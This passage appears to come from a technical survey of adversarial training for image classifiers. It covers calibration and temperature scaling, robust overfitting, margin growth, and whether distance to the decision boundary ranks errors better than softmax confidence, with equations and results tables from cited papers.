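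The reduction then starts from a confidence that is already too high. If a normal network gives a confidence of 0.99 to a group of test predictions of which 90% are correct, the formula above reduces this to 0.94 for $\beta = 0.05$, 0.90 for $\beta = 0.09$ and 0.79 for $\beta = 0.2$. The network is therefore still overconfident at $\beta = 0.05$, calibrated at $\beta = 0.09$ and underconfident at $\beta = 0.2$.

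Adversarial training is also prone to overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found on four datasets that training for too long substantially harms robust accuracy on test images. Stopping early matched the gains of nearly all the more elaborate methods published until then.

Confidence rises along with robust overfitting. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, compared the last checkpoint of a CIFAR-10 training run with the checkpoint that had the best robust accuracy. The last checkpoint was more certain on attacked training images, with predictions concentrated on the true class and logits that varied more between classes. The best checkpoint behaved more similarly on training and test images. When they changed the training to use attacked images that the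 model classified with less certainty, robust accuracy improved and overfitting decreased. They call the last checkpoint overconfident, but they measured its certainty and not the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, so their results don't show how well either checkpoint is calibrated.

### Labels that no longer fit the image

The derivation also assumes that the perturbation leaves the label shares unchanged. This is true for the training loss because each perturbed image keeps its original label. But *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) argues that the perturbation changes the correct label probabilities. If it makes an image that was certainly a cat only 90% likely to be one, still labeling every such image "cat" gives the training set about 10% label noise. The network then learns to be too certain about perturbed images.

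Their lower bound on this noise grows with the budget, at least while the budget is small. In experiments on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, robust overfitting also grew with the budget. Training with Gaussian perturbations produced no overfitting, even when the perturbations were very large.

Dong and colleagues replaced the hard labels with softer ones. They took the probabilities of a previously trained robust model, adjusted them with a temperature and mixed them with the original labels. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the drop in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints from 5.9 percentage points to 0.25.

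A larger perturbation budget can lower or raise confidence. It strengthens the attack, which lowers the confidence that minimises the loss, but it also makes overfitting more likely, which raises confidence again if training runs too long. Comparisons between budgets therefore depend on when training stopped.

### Temperatures of robust models

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* reports fitted temperatures for normal networks and for networks adversarially trained with two $L_2$ budgets. The researchers chose each temperature to minimise ECE on held-out clean images, so a temperature above 1 indicates overconfidence and one below 1 indicates underconfidence. On CIFAR-10, they stopped adversarial training early to avoid robust overfitting.

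| Dataset | Normal training | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.43 | about 1 | 0.86 |
| SVHN | 1.01 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.17 | 0.96 | 1.01 |

(The budgets are 0.25 and 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1, except on Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class version of ImageNet with larger images, where they are 1.75 and 3.5.)

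The two CIFAR rows fit the explanation well. The normal networks start out overconfident, and each increase in the budget lowers the temperature. At the larger budget, the CIFAR-10 network is still somewhat overconfident, while the CIFAR-100 network becomes underconfident. On SVHN the normal network is already calibrated, so adversarial training makes it underconfident.

The other two datasets show no steady decline as the budget increases. The 0.57 on SVHN is probably imprecise, because the network's ECE was only 0.8% before rescaling and 0.6% after. On Restricted ImageNet, half of the training images were clean, which may have weakened the effect.

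These budgets are small. A perturbation that changes every pixel value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 has an $L_2$ length of about 1.7, more than three times the larger CIFAR budget in the table. This may be why the $L_\infty$ models in *RobustBench* are mostly underconfident while the CIFAR-10 models here are not.

The evidence is less clear for attacked images. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) reports that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier was underconfident on clean images and not very overconfident on attacked ones. Dong and colleagues fitted temperatures to attacked images and got values between 1.23 and 1.53 on three datasets, which would suggest overconfidence. But they fitted the temperature together with the share of the original labels in the mix, so it doesn't directly measure the model's own calibration.

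Temperature scaling cannot exactly undo the shrinkage in the two-class derivation, because the temperature needed depends on the true probability. With $\beta = 0.2$, it is 0.59 for a true probability of 0.6, 0.48 for 0.9 and 0.29 for 0.99. Any single temperature therefore leaves some of these outputs too low or too high. This could be one reason rescaling removed most but not all of the calibration gap in *RobustBench*.

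Adversarial training also has effects beyond a general drop in confidence. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fitted each model's temperature on clean CIFAR-10 images and then measured ECE on corrupted ones. ECE was 11.3% for the normally trained network, 6.7% for one trained with an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255, and 5.8% for one trained with a small $L_2$ budget. Temperature scaling had already adjusted each model's overall confidence, so the differences come from how accuracy and confidence change when the images are corrupted.

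Expected calibration error (ECE) on corrupted images kept falling as the perturbation budget grew. Kireev and colleagues warn that this is to be expected, since a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated. Accuracy on corrupted images fell from 82.7% at a budget of 1/255 to 73.8% at 8/255, slightly below the normally trained network's accuracy.

### The order of rejection

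In the two-class derivation, lower confidence does not change which predictions a system rejects first. If $c$ is the confidence of the standard optimum, the confidence of the adversarial one is

$$c' = \tfrac12 + (1-2\beta)\left(c - \tfrac12\right)$$

For any $\beta$ below 0.5, this increases with $c$, so the inputs stay in the same order. (At 0.5 and above, the attacker could reduce at least one label's probability to zero for any output, and the loss would have no finite minimum.) The predicted classes don't change either, so the derivation can't explain the accuracy real networks lose in adversarial training.

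The order can change when $\beta$ differs between inputs. Take one image with $z = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.3$, and another with $z = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.05$. The best outputs are 0.68 and 0.77, so the system rejects the first image before the second, even though its prediction is a quarter as likely to be wrong. Confidence then depends on how easy an image is to attack as well as how ambiguous it is.

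Adversarial training lowers confidence most on easily attacked images, which can change how a classifier ranks images by confidence. This can only harm an ideal classifier, because the true probabilities already give the best possible order, but it could help a real one. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* found that normal networks are badly calibrated on easily attacked images. If they are overconfident on those images, adversarial training lowers confidence most where it is least justified. On ImageNet, however, the most easily attacked images were relatively well calibrated.

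Label smoothing, a common training technique, can make a classifier worse at ranking examples by confidence, even though the ideal output under smoothing preserves the correct order. It replaces each hard label with a mixture of that label and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes, so the ideal output becomes $(1-a)p + a/K$, where $p$ is the true probability and $a$ is the amount of smoothing. With two classes and $a = 2\beta$, this equals the adversarial optimum derived above.

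Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing consistently made rejection worse in image classification and segmentation. On ImageNet, every network trained with label smoothing had to reject nearly everything to keep the error rate among accepted predictions to 1%. In theory label smoothing shouldn't affect rejection, but this holds only where the network fits the data well. Where it doesn't, Xia and colleagues show from the gradients of the loss that label smoothing pushes the largest logit down harder when the prediction is likely to be correct than when it is likely to be wrong. This brings the largest logits of correct and wrong predictions closer together.

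The example does not involve adversarial training, which has different gradients. But because of it, we can't safely infer from the two-class formula that robust networks rank their errors as well as normal ones do.

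## The view that adversarial training widens the margin of right and wrong predictions alike

A system can reject likely errors by robust radius, the distance from an input to the decision boundary, as well as by confidence. Wrong predictions usually have a smaller radius than correct ones, so the system rejects the inputs with the smallest radius. Yan and Weng argue that adversarial training doesn't help this method, because it enlarges the radius of correct and wrong predictions alike.

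One study compared three ways of training a ResNet-18 by measuring the median radius of its correct and wrong predictions. The three were standard training, adversarial training, and a reversed version of adversarial training, which uses the perturbed image with the lowest loss within the perturbation budget. Reversed training therefore penalizes a mistake only lightly if a perturbation within that budget would correct it.

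| Training | Median radius × 10⁴, correct | Median radius × 10⁴, wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.8293 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.8249 |
| Reversed adversarial | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.8246 |

(Radii in the $L_\infty$ norm; the budget is 0.001 for both kinds of adversarial training.)

Adversarial training made the median radius 3.7 times as large for correct predictions and 2.9 times as large for wrong ones. Reversed training shrank both by a factor of about 3.6. The median radius of correct predictions therefore varies 13-fold across the three networks, while the AUROC varies by less than 0.005. The difference in AUROC is probably noise, because the standard deviation of the AUROC over three runs was between about 0.001 and 0.012 in the paper's main CIFAR-10 results.

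These distances are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the budget of 0.001 is about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255, and a change too small for an 8-bit image file to store flips half of the standard network's correct predictions. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) attributes standard networks' closeness to the boundary to standard training, which increases the smallest margin in the data but greatly reduces the average one.

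### The mechanism in a linear classifier

Take two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ that predicts the sign of $f(x)$. The product $y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss $\ell(y f(x))$ falls as it rises. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to $\epsilon$ does the most damage by moving every value against its weight. This lowers $y f(x)$ by $\epsilon |w_j|$ for each pixel value $j$, or $\epsilon \|w\|_1$ in total, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss and the robust radius are therefore

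$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(y f(x+\delta)\big) = \ell\big(y f(x) - \epsilon \|w\|_1\big), \qquad r(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_1}$$

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves the corresponding result for $L_2$ perturbations, with the Euclidean length of $w$ in place of $\|w\|_1$.

Rescaling the weights changes no radius, so training can increase the radii only by reducing $\|w\|_1$ relative to the outputs, for example by dropping weak features. Increasing a positive weight $w_j$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes $y f(x)$ by $\delta y x_j$, but it also increases the attacker's damage by $\delta \epsilon$. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weight towards zero unless $y x_j$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in an average that counts high-loss images most.

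Suppose a classifier has one weight of 1 and twenty weights of 0.1, so that $\|w\|_1 = 3$. A prediction's radius is the size of its output divided by this norm, so a correct prediction with an output of 1.5 has a radius of 0.5, and a wrong one with an output of size 0.3 has a radius of 0.1. Removing the twenty weak weights lowers the norm to 1 but the outputs only to 1.2 and 0.25, so the radii are also 1.2 and 0.25. Both radii have grown about 2.5 times, and the correct prediction still ranks above the wrong one.

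The denominator is the same for every input, so it can't affect the order, but the outputs can if the weak features matter more for some images than for others. For example, a second correct prediction might have an output of 0.5, with 0.35 of that coming from the weak features. Its radius would fall from 0.17 to 0.15, while the wrong prediction's radius would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 and become the larger of the two. So even in a linear classifier, adversarial training can shrink the radius of a correct prediction and change the ranking.

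Reversed training has the opposite effect. When the perturbation favors the true class as much as possible, the loss is $\ell(y f(x) + \epsilon\|w\|_1)$. Large weights on weak features lower this loss, so the radius shrinks for both right and wrong predictions.

In *PUMA*, Maroto and Frossard (2024) ran an experiment that fits this account. They generated random inputs with 200 features, labelled each by the sign of its first feature alone, and trained a linear classifier on FGSM examples. A perturbation budget of 0.001 brought the learned weights slightly closer to the true rule, and 0.01 brought them much closer. Larger budgets reversed the benefit because they pushed many inputs across the true boundary without changing their labels. Maroto and Frossard explain the benefit as data augmentation that reduces overfitting. The penalty on $\|w\|_1$ would also produce it, since the true rule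 uses a single feature. They treat this choice of rule as harmless, but training against an $L_\infty$ attack favours rules with few features, so the benefit might be smaller if the true rule used all 200.

Deep networks have no single denominator, but the MNIST result of Shafahi and colleagues fits the same account, since the estimated radius was larger even though the logit gap was smaller.

### Why the AUROC doesn't rise

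The ratio of the two median radii in Yan and Weng's table rises from 5.3 under standard training to 6.8 under adversarial training. By this measure, right and wrong predictions moved apart, so "alike" is not quite accurate. The AUROC nevertheless stays the same because it depends on how much the two groups overlap, which medians don't show.

For example, three correct predictions might have radii of 1, 9 and 10, and three wrong ones radii of 0.5, 1.7 and 3. The correct prediction has the larger radius in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. If training changes the radii to 3, 33 and 40 for the correct predictions and 1.5, 5 and 9 for the wrong ones, the ratio of the medians rises from 5.3 to 6.6, but the AUROC stays at 0.78. The correct prediction nearest the boundary still has a smaller radius than two of the wrong ones, which the ratio of the medians doesn't reflect.

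The table also implies that the radii did not all grow by the same factor. If the logarithms of the radii are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups, that standard deviation must have increased by about 17%, or the AUROC would have risen with the ratio. The radii of some correct predictions grew much less than those of others, or the radii of some wrong predictions grew much more.

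Multiplying every radius by the same factor would not change the ranking of predictions, but a threshold chosen for the standard network would no longer suit the adversarially trained one. Suppose a system rejects every input with a radius below $5 \times 10^{-4}$. Under the same assumption of normal curves, it would accept about 19% of the standard network's errors and 68% of its correct predictions, compared with about 50% and 90% for the adversarially trained network. A user who replaces a standard network with a robust one therefore has to choose the threshold again, using labelled images.

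Wider margins do help with a different task, detecting attacked inputs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) calls adversarial training a "margin-enlarging primitive" and reports that it improved the trade-off between caught attacks and false alarms for a CIFAR-10 network. When the boundary is farther away, an attack with a limited budget can push an image only a short way past it, which makes attacked images easier to distinguish from clean ones. Misclassified clean images can't be distinguished in this way, because their margins may have grown too.

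Yan and Weng based their diagnosis on one small network and one small budget. Elsewhere in the same paper, adversarial training alone raised a larger network's AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955, so it does not always leave the ranking unchanged.

### Errors in training and errors in testing

On a misclassified *training* image, adversarial training does the reverse of what Yan and Weng describe: it pulls the boundary towards the image. The gradient of the linear classifier's loss shows this. With the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, one training image changes the weights in proportion to

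$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\big(y x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big), \qquad m = y f(x) - \epsilon\|w\|_1$$

The $yx$ part raises $y f(x)$. If the prediction is right, this moves the boundary further from the image. If it is wrong, $y f(x)$ is negative, and raising it moves the boundary toward the image and eventually past it, which corrects the prediction. The fraction in front is near 1 for a badly misclassified image and near 0 for one classified correctly by a wide margin, so training errors affect the weights most. The $-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ part shrinks every weight, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

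The following explanation of why errors on test images gain radius is reasoning, not a measured result. With a small budget, a large network soon classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so few errors are left for training to correct by moving the boundary towards them. The remaining loss comes from correct predictions, and training reduces it by moving the boundary away from them and making the output less sensitive to the pixels. A misclassified test image isn't in the training loss, so training doesn't move the boundary towards it to correct the error, but the output becomes less sensitive to its pixels too. The image may also resemble training images of the class the network wrongly assigns to it. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, moving the boundary away from similar training dogs would also move it away from the cat.

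This explanation is weaker for large budgets, which leave more training errors. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images under an $L_2$ budget of 2.5, five times the larger CIFAR budget in the temperature table above. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05. This share includes the training errors, because the paper defines the margin of a misclassified image as zero. Other images had margins above 2.5.

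### Margins that grow unevenly

Ding and colleagues explain the uneven growth by comparing the budget with each image's current margin. Adversarial training lowers the worst loss within distance $\epsilon$ of the image:

- If $\epsilon$ equals the margin, the worst point lies on the boundary, and lowering the loss there increases the margin.
- If $\epsilon$ is smaller, lowering the loss increases a lower bound on the margin.
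- If $\epsilon$ is larger, the worst point lies beyond the boundary. Lowering the loss there increases only an upper bound, and the margin itself can shrink.

A fixed perturbation budget helps images that are already far from the decision boundary and may do nothing for those close to it. At a budget of 24/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm, ordinary adversarial training reached a clean accuracy of 10.9% on ten classes, about what guessing would give. When Ding and colleagues raised the budget gradually from zero to the same value, clean accuracy reached 58.4%.

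Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how fast the boundary moves relative to individual images. Let $\phi$ be the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, $\hat{x}$ the boundary point nearest to the image, and $\theta'$ the rate at which training changes the weights. For $L_\infty$ perturbations, the radius of a correct prediction changes at the rate

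$$s = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x}) \cdot \theta'}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_1}$$

A positive $s$ means the boundary is moving away. For a linear classifier the denominator is $\|w\|_1$, as before. In a deep network it is the sensitivity at the nearest boundary point, so the same change in the logits moves the boundary further where the network is less sensitive.

Xu and colleagues applied a single step of adversarial training at 8/255 to two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one from standard training and one from adversarial training. Among correctly classified images with a radius below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the step used those images. Margins can still grow on average over many steps, but adversarial training doesn't widen every one. The experiment covers only correct predictions on training images, so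 it can't confirm or refute what Yan and Weng found for errors, but it makes the uneven growth implied by their table more plausible.

Both groups designed training methods that focus on small margins. Xu and colleagues minimise a loss that decreases exponentially with the radius, so a small radius adds much more to the loss than a large one. Ding and colleagues perturb each correctly classified image just far enough to reach the boundary and train on it there, until its margin reaches a chosen maximum. They train on misclassified images without perturbing them. In the experiment with 500 images, this method reduced the share of margins below 0.05 from 37.8% to 20.4%.

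These methods could help with rejection, since the correct predictions with the smallest radii are the ones whose radii overlap with those of errors. But the training could also widen the margins of test errors, and neither group measured how well the radius ranks correct predictions above errors.

### Failure cases that adversarial training over-learns

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that the images an adversarially trained network leaves close to the decision boundary are learned better than the others. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with twenty steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 and found that the logits changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed.

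Adversarial training aims for outputs that don't change under attack, and by that standard the network had learned the failure cases better. Wang and Liu conclude that the boundary is too close to these images, so even a small change in the logits carries them across. The radius is small because the logit margin is small even relative to how slowly the logits change. They think making the network even less sensitive to the perturbation would remove information it needs to place the boundary properly.

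This result fits the view that adversarial training lowers sensitivity for both successes and failures. But the failure cases are all the images that the network misclassifies after the attack, so they include both clean errors and correct predictions near the boundary. The result therefore doesn't show how adversarial training changes the radius of a clean error.

Two simpler explanations are also possible. Images that the network is unsure about may have smaller logits, which would make the same relative change look smaller. Wang and Liu report the reverse pattern for networks without adversarial training, but they tested those networks with random noise, not PGD, so the contrast could come from the attack as well as the training.

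Their remedy adds a loss term that makes the logits change steadily between the clean image and the attacked one, so that halfway between the two they should have made half of the change. On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of ordinary adversarial training from 82.9% to 83.2% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 48.0%. When added to MART, which gives misclassified images extra weight, the remedy reduced clean accuracy from 77.9% to 75.4%. They don't report whether the remedy makes errors easier to detect.

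### Excessive margins and budgets for individual images

Other researchers object that wide margins reduce accuracy. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training causes an "unwarranted increase in the margin" along certain adversarial directions. Their method, helper-based adversarial training, adds deliberately mislabelled examples to limit the increase. It notably improved accuracy without reducing robustness, which leaves fewer errors for selective prediction to catch.

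Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, blame excessive margins partly on the use of one budget for every image. When they trained networks with increasing budgets, robust accuracy rose by less and less while clean accuracy kept falling. They therefore use an already robust network to estimate each training image's margin and set its budget accordingly:

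| Training image | Budget |
|---|---|
| Misclassified | 0 |
| Correct, smallest 40% of margins | The largest margin in this group |
| Correct, next 30% | The average margin in this group |
| Correct, largest 30% | The smallest margin in this group |

A second robust network, trained with a smaller perturbation budget of 6/255, guides the logits on clean images to keep the boundary from moving too far. The resulting networks had higher clean accuracy than other adversarially trained networks and competitive robust accuracy.

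Setting the perturbation budget to zero for misclassified training images, as Ding's group also does in effect, avoids training the network to be robust on images it still gets wrong. It does not bring the decision boundary closer to misclassified test images, which have no budget. Yan and Weng's own training method goes further by giving misclassified training images a perturbation that lowers their loss.

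Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested which images need the full perturbation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation of 8/255, using misclassified images only in their clean form. They defined boundary images as correctly classified images that an attack of 0.8/255 could cause the model to misclassify. Cutting the perturbation of these images to 0.8/255 or to zero hardly affected robustness, and some perturbation gave better clean accuracy. Cutting it for all the other images severely reduced robustness. So fully perturbing the images nearest the boundary adds little robustness and can reduce accuracy.

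Maroto and Frossard reached a similar conclusion with a larger training set, which included a million generated images. Their method removes the images with the largest margins and lowers the budget for those with the smallest. It raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 87.9% to 91.4% without changing its robust accuracy of 58.5%. Removing the easiest 22% of images without changing any budgets raised clean accuracy only to 88.9% and reduced robust accuracy to 57.4%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the lower budgets. Maroto and Frossard attribute the harm from full perturbations near the boundary to the kind of label noise that Dong and colleagues described.

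Lower budgets near the boundary raise accuracy but may make rejection worse, because training then does less to move correct predictions away from the boundary, where errors are most common. A network trained this way could make fewer errors and still be worse at ranking them below its correct predictions. Maroto and Frossard, like the other groups that vary the budget, measured accuracy and robustness but not ranking.

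In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) perturb only 25% of the images in each batch and train on the rest unperturbed. They favour images with small logit margins, which lie near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under forty steps of PGD was 40.3%, compared with 38.0% when they perturbed every image and 30.2% when they chose the 25% at random.

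This conflicts less with the Wang group's result than it seems to. A quarter of each batch probably includes many images beyond the 0.8/255 limit, and a small logit margin doesn't guarantee a small radius. The baseline is also weak. Full adversarial training reached only 78.7% clean accuracy in this experiment, whereas Wang and Liu report 82.9% for the same architecture and budget, with 50.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD.

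Other methods that focus on images near the boundary have done poorly against stronger attacks. Wang and Liu compare published methods on a PreActResNet-18, including GAIRAT and MAIL, which give such images more weight, and the method of Ding and colleagues. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, these three had robust accuracies between 37% and 40%, while the rest reached 48% to 51%.

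## Distance to the decision boundary as a confidence score

A classifier produces its softmax confidence with every prediction, but estimating the robust radius takes extra computation. That computation is justified only if the radius helps identify errors that can't be found from softmax confidence. The radius does help on CIFAR-10, but softmax confidence ranks errors better on ImageNet.

### Estimating the radius quickly

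Attacks such as FAB and DeepFool search for the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction, but they are slow. Yan and Weng designed two faster estimators, RR-BS and RR-Fast, after finding that error detection doesn't need a very accurate radius. Both move the image along a single direction, the one FGSM would use. The true label is unknown when the classifier is in use, so they compute the loss with the predicted label $\hat{y}$ instead:

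$$d = \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, \hat{y})\big)$$

RR-BS then searches along this direction:

1. Start with a small distance $r$ and double it until the prediction at $x + r d$ differs from the prediction at $x$.
2. Take the last distance that left the prediction unchanged and the first that changed it. The boundary lies between them.
3. Test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat.

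Estimating the distance to the decision boundary by searching along one direction takes one backward pass and up to 25 forward passes. The estimate tends to be too large, because another direction may reach the boundary sooner.

RR-Fast replaces the search with a straight-line extrapolation. Let $h_i(t)$ be the logit of class $i$ after the image has moved a distance $t$ along $d$. One extra forward pass, at $t = 0.01$, gives an approximate slope $h_i'$ for every class at once:

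$$h_i' \approx \frac{h_i(0.01) - h_i(0)}{0.01}$$

If the logits kept changing at these rates, class $i$ would draw level with the predicted class when $h_{\hat{y}}(0) + t\,h_{\hat{y}}' = h_i(0) + t\,h_i'$. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t_i = \frac{h_{\hat{y}}(0) - h_i(0)}{h_i' - h_{\hat{y}}'}$$

The estimated radius is the smallest positive $t_i$. A negative value means that class $i$ is falling further behind, so RR-Fast ignores it.

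Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 5 and a slope of −100, and the runner-up has a logit of 2 and a slope of +200. The gap of 3 closes at a rate of 300, so the two logits are equal at a distance of 0.01. A third class with a logit of only 1 but a slope of +700 would match the predicted class sooner, at $4/800 = 0.005$. The radius therefore depends on how fast each gap closes as well as on its size.

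Yan and Weng's printed formula has the sign of the denominator reversed. As printed, it would give −0.01 for the runner-up and discard it, along with every other class that is gaining on the predicted class. This is presumably a misprint, since RR-Fast could hardly have worked as well as it did with the wrong sign.

The step of 0.01 is about eleven times the median radius of correct predictions in the paper's standard ResNet-18, assuming the same pixel scale, so for many images the slope is an average over a distance extending well past the boundary. RR-Fast may be an inaccurate estimate of distance but still rank images well.

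Temperature doesn't change the exact radius, but it changes both estimates. The gradient of the loss is a sum of the directions towards the other classes, weighted by their probabilities, and a low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the runner-up. Yan and Weng chose the temperature using a fifth of the test images and found their results were not very sensitive to it.

### Radius against softmax on the same network

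Yan and Weng compared the scores on one WRN-28-10 for CIFAR-10. They had trained this model with their own method to increase the radius of correct predictions only.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC × 1000 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.9373 | 33.8% | 2.36 | 952 |
| RR-Fast | 0.9574 | 16.2% | 1.53 | 825 |
| DeepFool | 0.9583 | 17.2% | 1.42 | 6 |
| RR-BS | 0.9585 | 13.7% | 1.60 | 60 |
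| FAB | 0.9634 | 14.3% | 1.27 | 18 |
| RR-BS with PGD | 0.9649 | 13.5% | 1.14 | 9 |

Every estimate of the radius ranked errors better than softmax confidence did, and RR-Fast achieved most of the gain while running nearly as fast as softmax. But plain softmax would probably be faster than the table suggests, because Yan and Weng first nudge each image in the direction that raises its confidence, which takes a backward pass.

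The FPR95 values are much less certain than the AUROCs. For softmax, FPR95 had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points over three random splits of the test set. The network makes only about 190 errors on the 8,000 images left for testing, so the threshold that detects 95% of them depends on the ten or so errors with the highest scores.

The advantage of the radius disappears on datasets with more classes. The next table compares softmax with RR-BS on five networks, all trained with Yan and Weng's method.

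| Dataset and network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, RR-BS | AURC × 1000, softmax | AURC × 1000, RR-BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.9373 | 0.9585 | 2.36 | 1.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.9412 | 0.9480 | 3.77 | 3.60 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 0.8935 | 0.8928 | 41.11 | 39.10 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.8693 | 0.8635 | 69.23 | 67.73 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.8679 | 0.8465 | 64.99 | 71.85 |

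Softmax confidence and distance to the decision boundary are about equally good scores on CIFAR-100, but softmax confidence is clearly better on ImageNet, possibly because it reflects all the competing classes, while the distance depends only on the nearest boundary. An ImageNet photograph can have many plausible labels, and with a thousand classes, a single direction is also less likely to lead to the nearest one.

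The radius may outperform softmax even without training that targets it, though such training might be expected to favour the radius. A standard WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.9261 with the radius (RR-BS) and 0.8980 with softmax. If both results come from the same network, the radius improved AUROC by 0.028, slightly more than the 0.021 improvement after the targeted training.

Yan and Weng attribute the gain to overconfident errors. As they raised the confidence threshold for keeping predictions, every score became worse at separating right from wrong predictions, but the radius worsened the least.

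### When the two scores must agree

If an attack reduced the logit margin at the same rate (the slope) for every image, the radius and the margin would rank predictions identically. This happens in a two-class linear classifier, where confidence also gives the same ranking.

Randomised smoothing produces deep classifiers in which a guaranteed radius and a form of confidence do agree exactly. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy with an ordinary network, and predicts the most frequent class. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives that class. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, use a bound that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. It guarantees that no perturbation with an $L_2$ length below

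$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a $p$ of 0.9 guarantees a radius of 0.32 and a $p$ of 0.99 guarantees 0.58. (At 0.5 or below there is no guarantee.)

The certified radius $R$ always rises with $p$, so rejecting the predictions with the smallest $R$ is the same as rejecting those with the lowest $p$. Ranking predictions by $R$ therefore can't catch errors that ranking them by $p$ would miss. This applies to the certified radius, which may be smaller than the true one. Here $p$ is a share of votes, not the softmax output of the underlying network. Jeong and colleagues point out that in standard networks, confidence and robustness aren't guaranteed to be linked in this way.

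In standard networks, the slope varies from image to image. Two images with a logit margin of 3 can have almost the same confidence, but if their slopes are 300 and 1,000, their radii are 0.01 and 0.003. This difference in radius helps detect errors only if wrong predictions tend to have steeper slopes than correct ones with similar confidence.

### Errors that are closer than their confidence implies

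In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) used an attack that uses only the predicted labels to find a small perturbation that changes each prediction. They then fitted a smooth curve of perturbation size against confidence. An image's adversarial distance is the size of its perturbation minus the size the curve predicts for its confidence. A negative value means that the image lies closer to the decision boundary than is typical for images with the same confidence.

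They applied the measure to three two-class networks, using only predictions of one class made with confidence above 65%. With two classes, confidence determines the logit margin, so images can deviate from the curve only because their slopes differ or because the attack or the curve is inaccurate. In each of 1,000 trials, they took 2,000 test images and checked the labels of the 50 with the lowest adversarial distance.

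On pictures of cats and dogs, the networks made four times as many errors on the first 20 images as their confidence implied, and more than twice as many on the full 50. On randomly chosen images, they made about as many errors as implied. The networks had already been temperature-scaled, so the excess errors didn't come from a general overconfidence that rescaling could have removed.

However, Bennette and colleagues set up all three networks to make confident errors. They trained the first without black cats, and the errors they found were mostly light-furred dogs, or dogs on light backgrounds, that it classified as cats. They trained the second on colour photographs and tested it on greyscale ones, and they overfitted the third. The result also concerns only the most extreme 1% to 2.5% of the images, and the advantage shrank as they checked more. A score can be very good at finding a few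 such errors without improving the AUROC much.

*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to any kind of data and tests it on three support vector machines. The method found errors at about the expected rate in one, twice the expected rate in another, and a much higher rate than expected in the third, which distinguishes types of yeast.

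The yeast result is weak evidence for distance as a confidence score because that classifier is linear, so its exact distances and confidences should rank predictions identically. Every search method found more errors than expected on yeast because the classifier was badly overconfident. Adversarial distance probably outperformed the other methods because of imperfections in the fitted curve or the attack.

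*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* found that classifiers were poorly calibrated on images near the decision boundary, where they were more overconfident. This is limited evidence about the effect of distance itself, because these images also had lower confidence, and the greater overconfidence could be related to confidence alone.

### Mild perturbations

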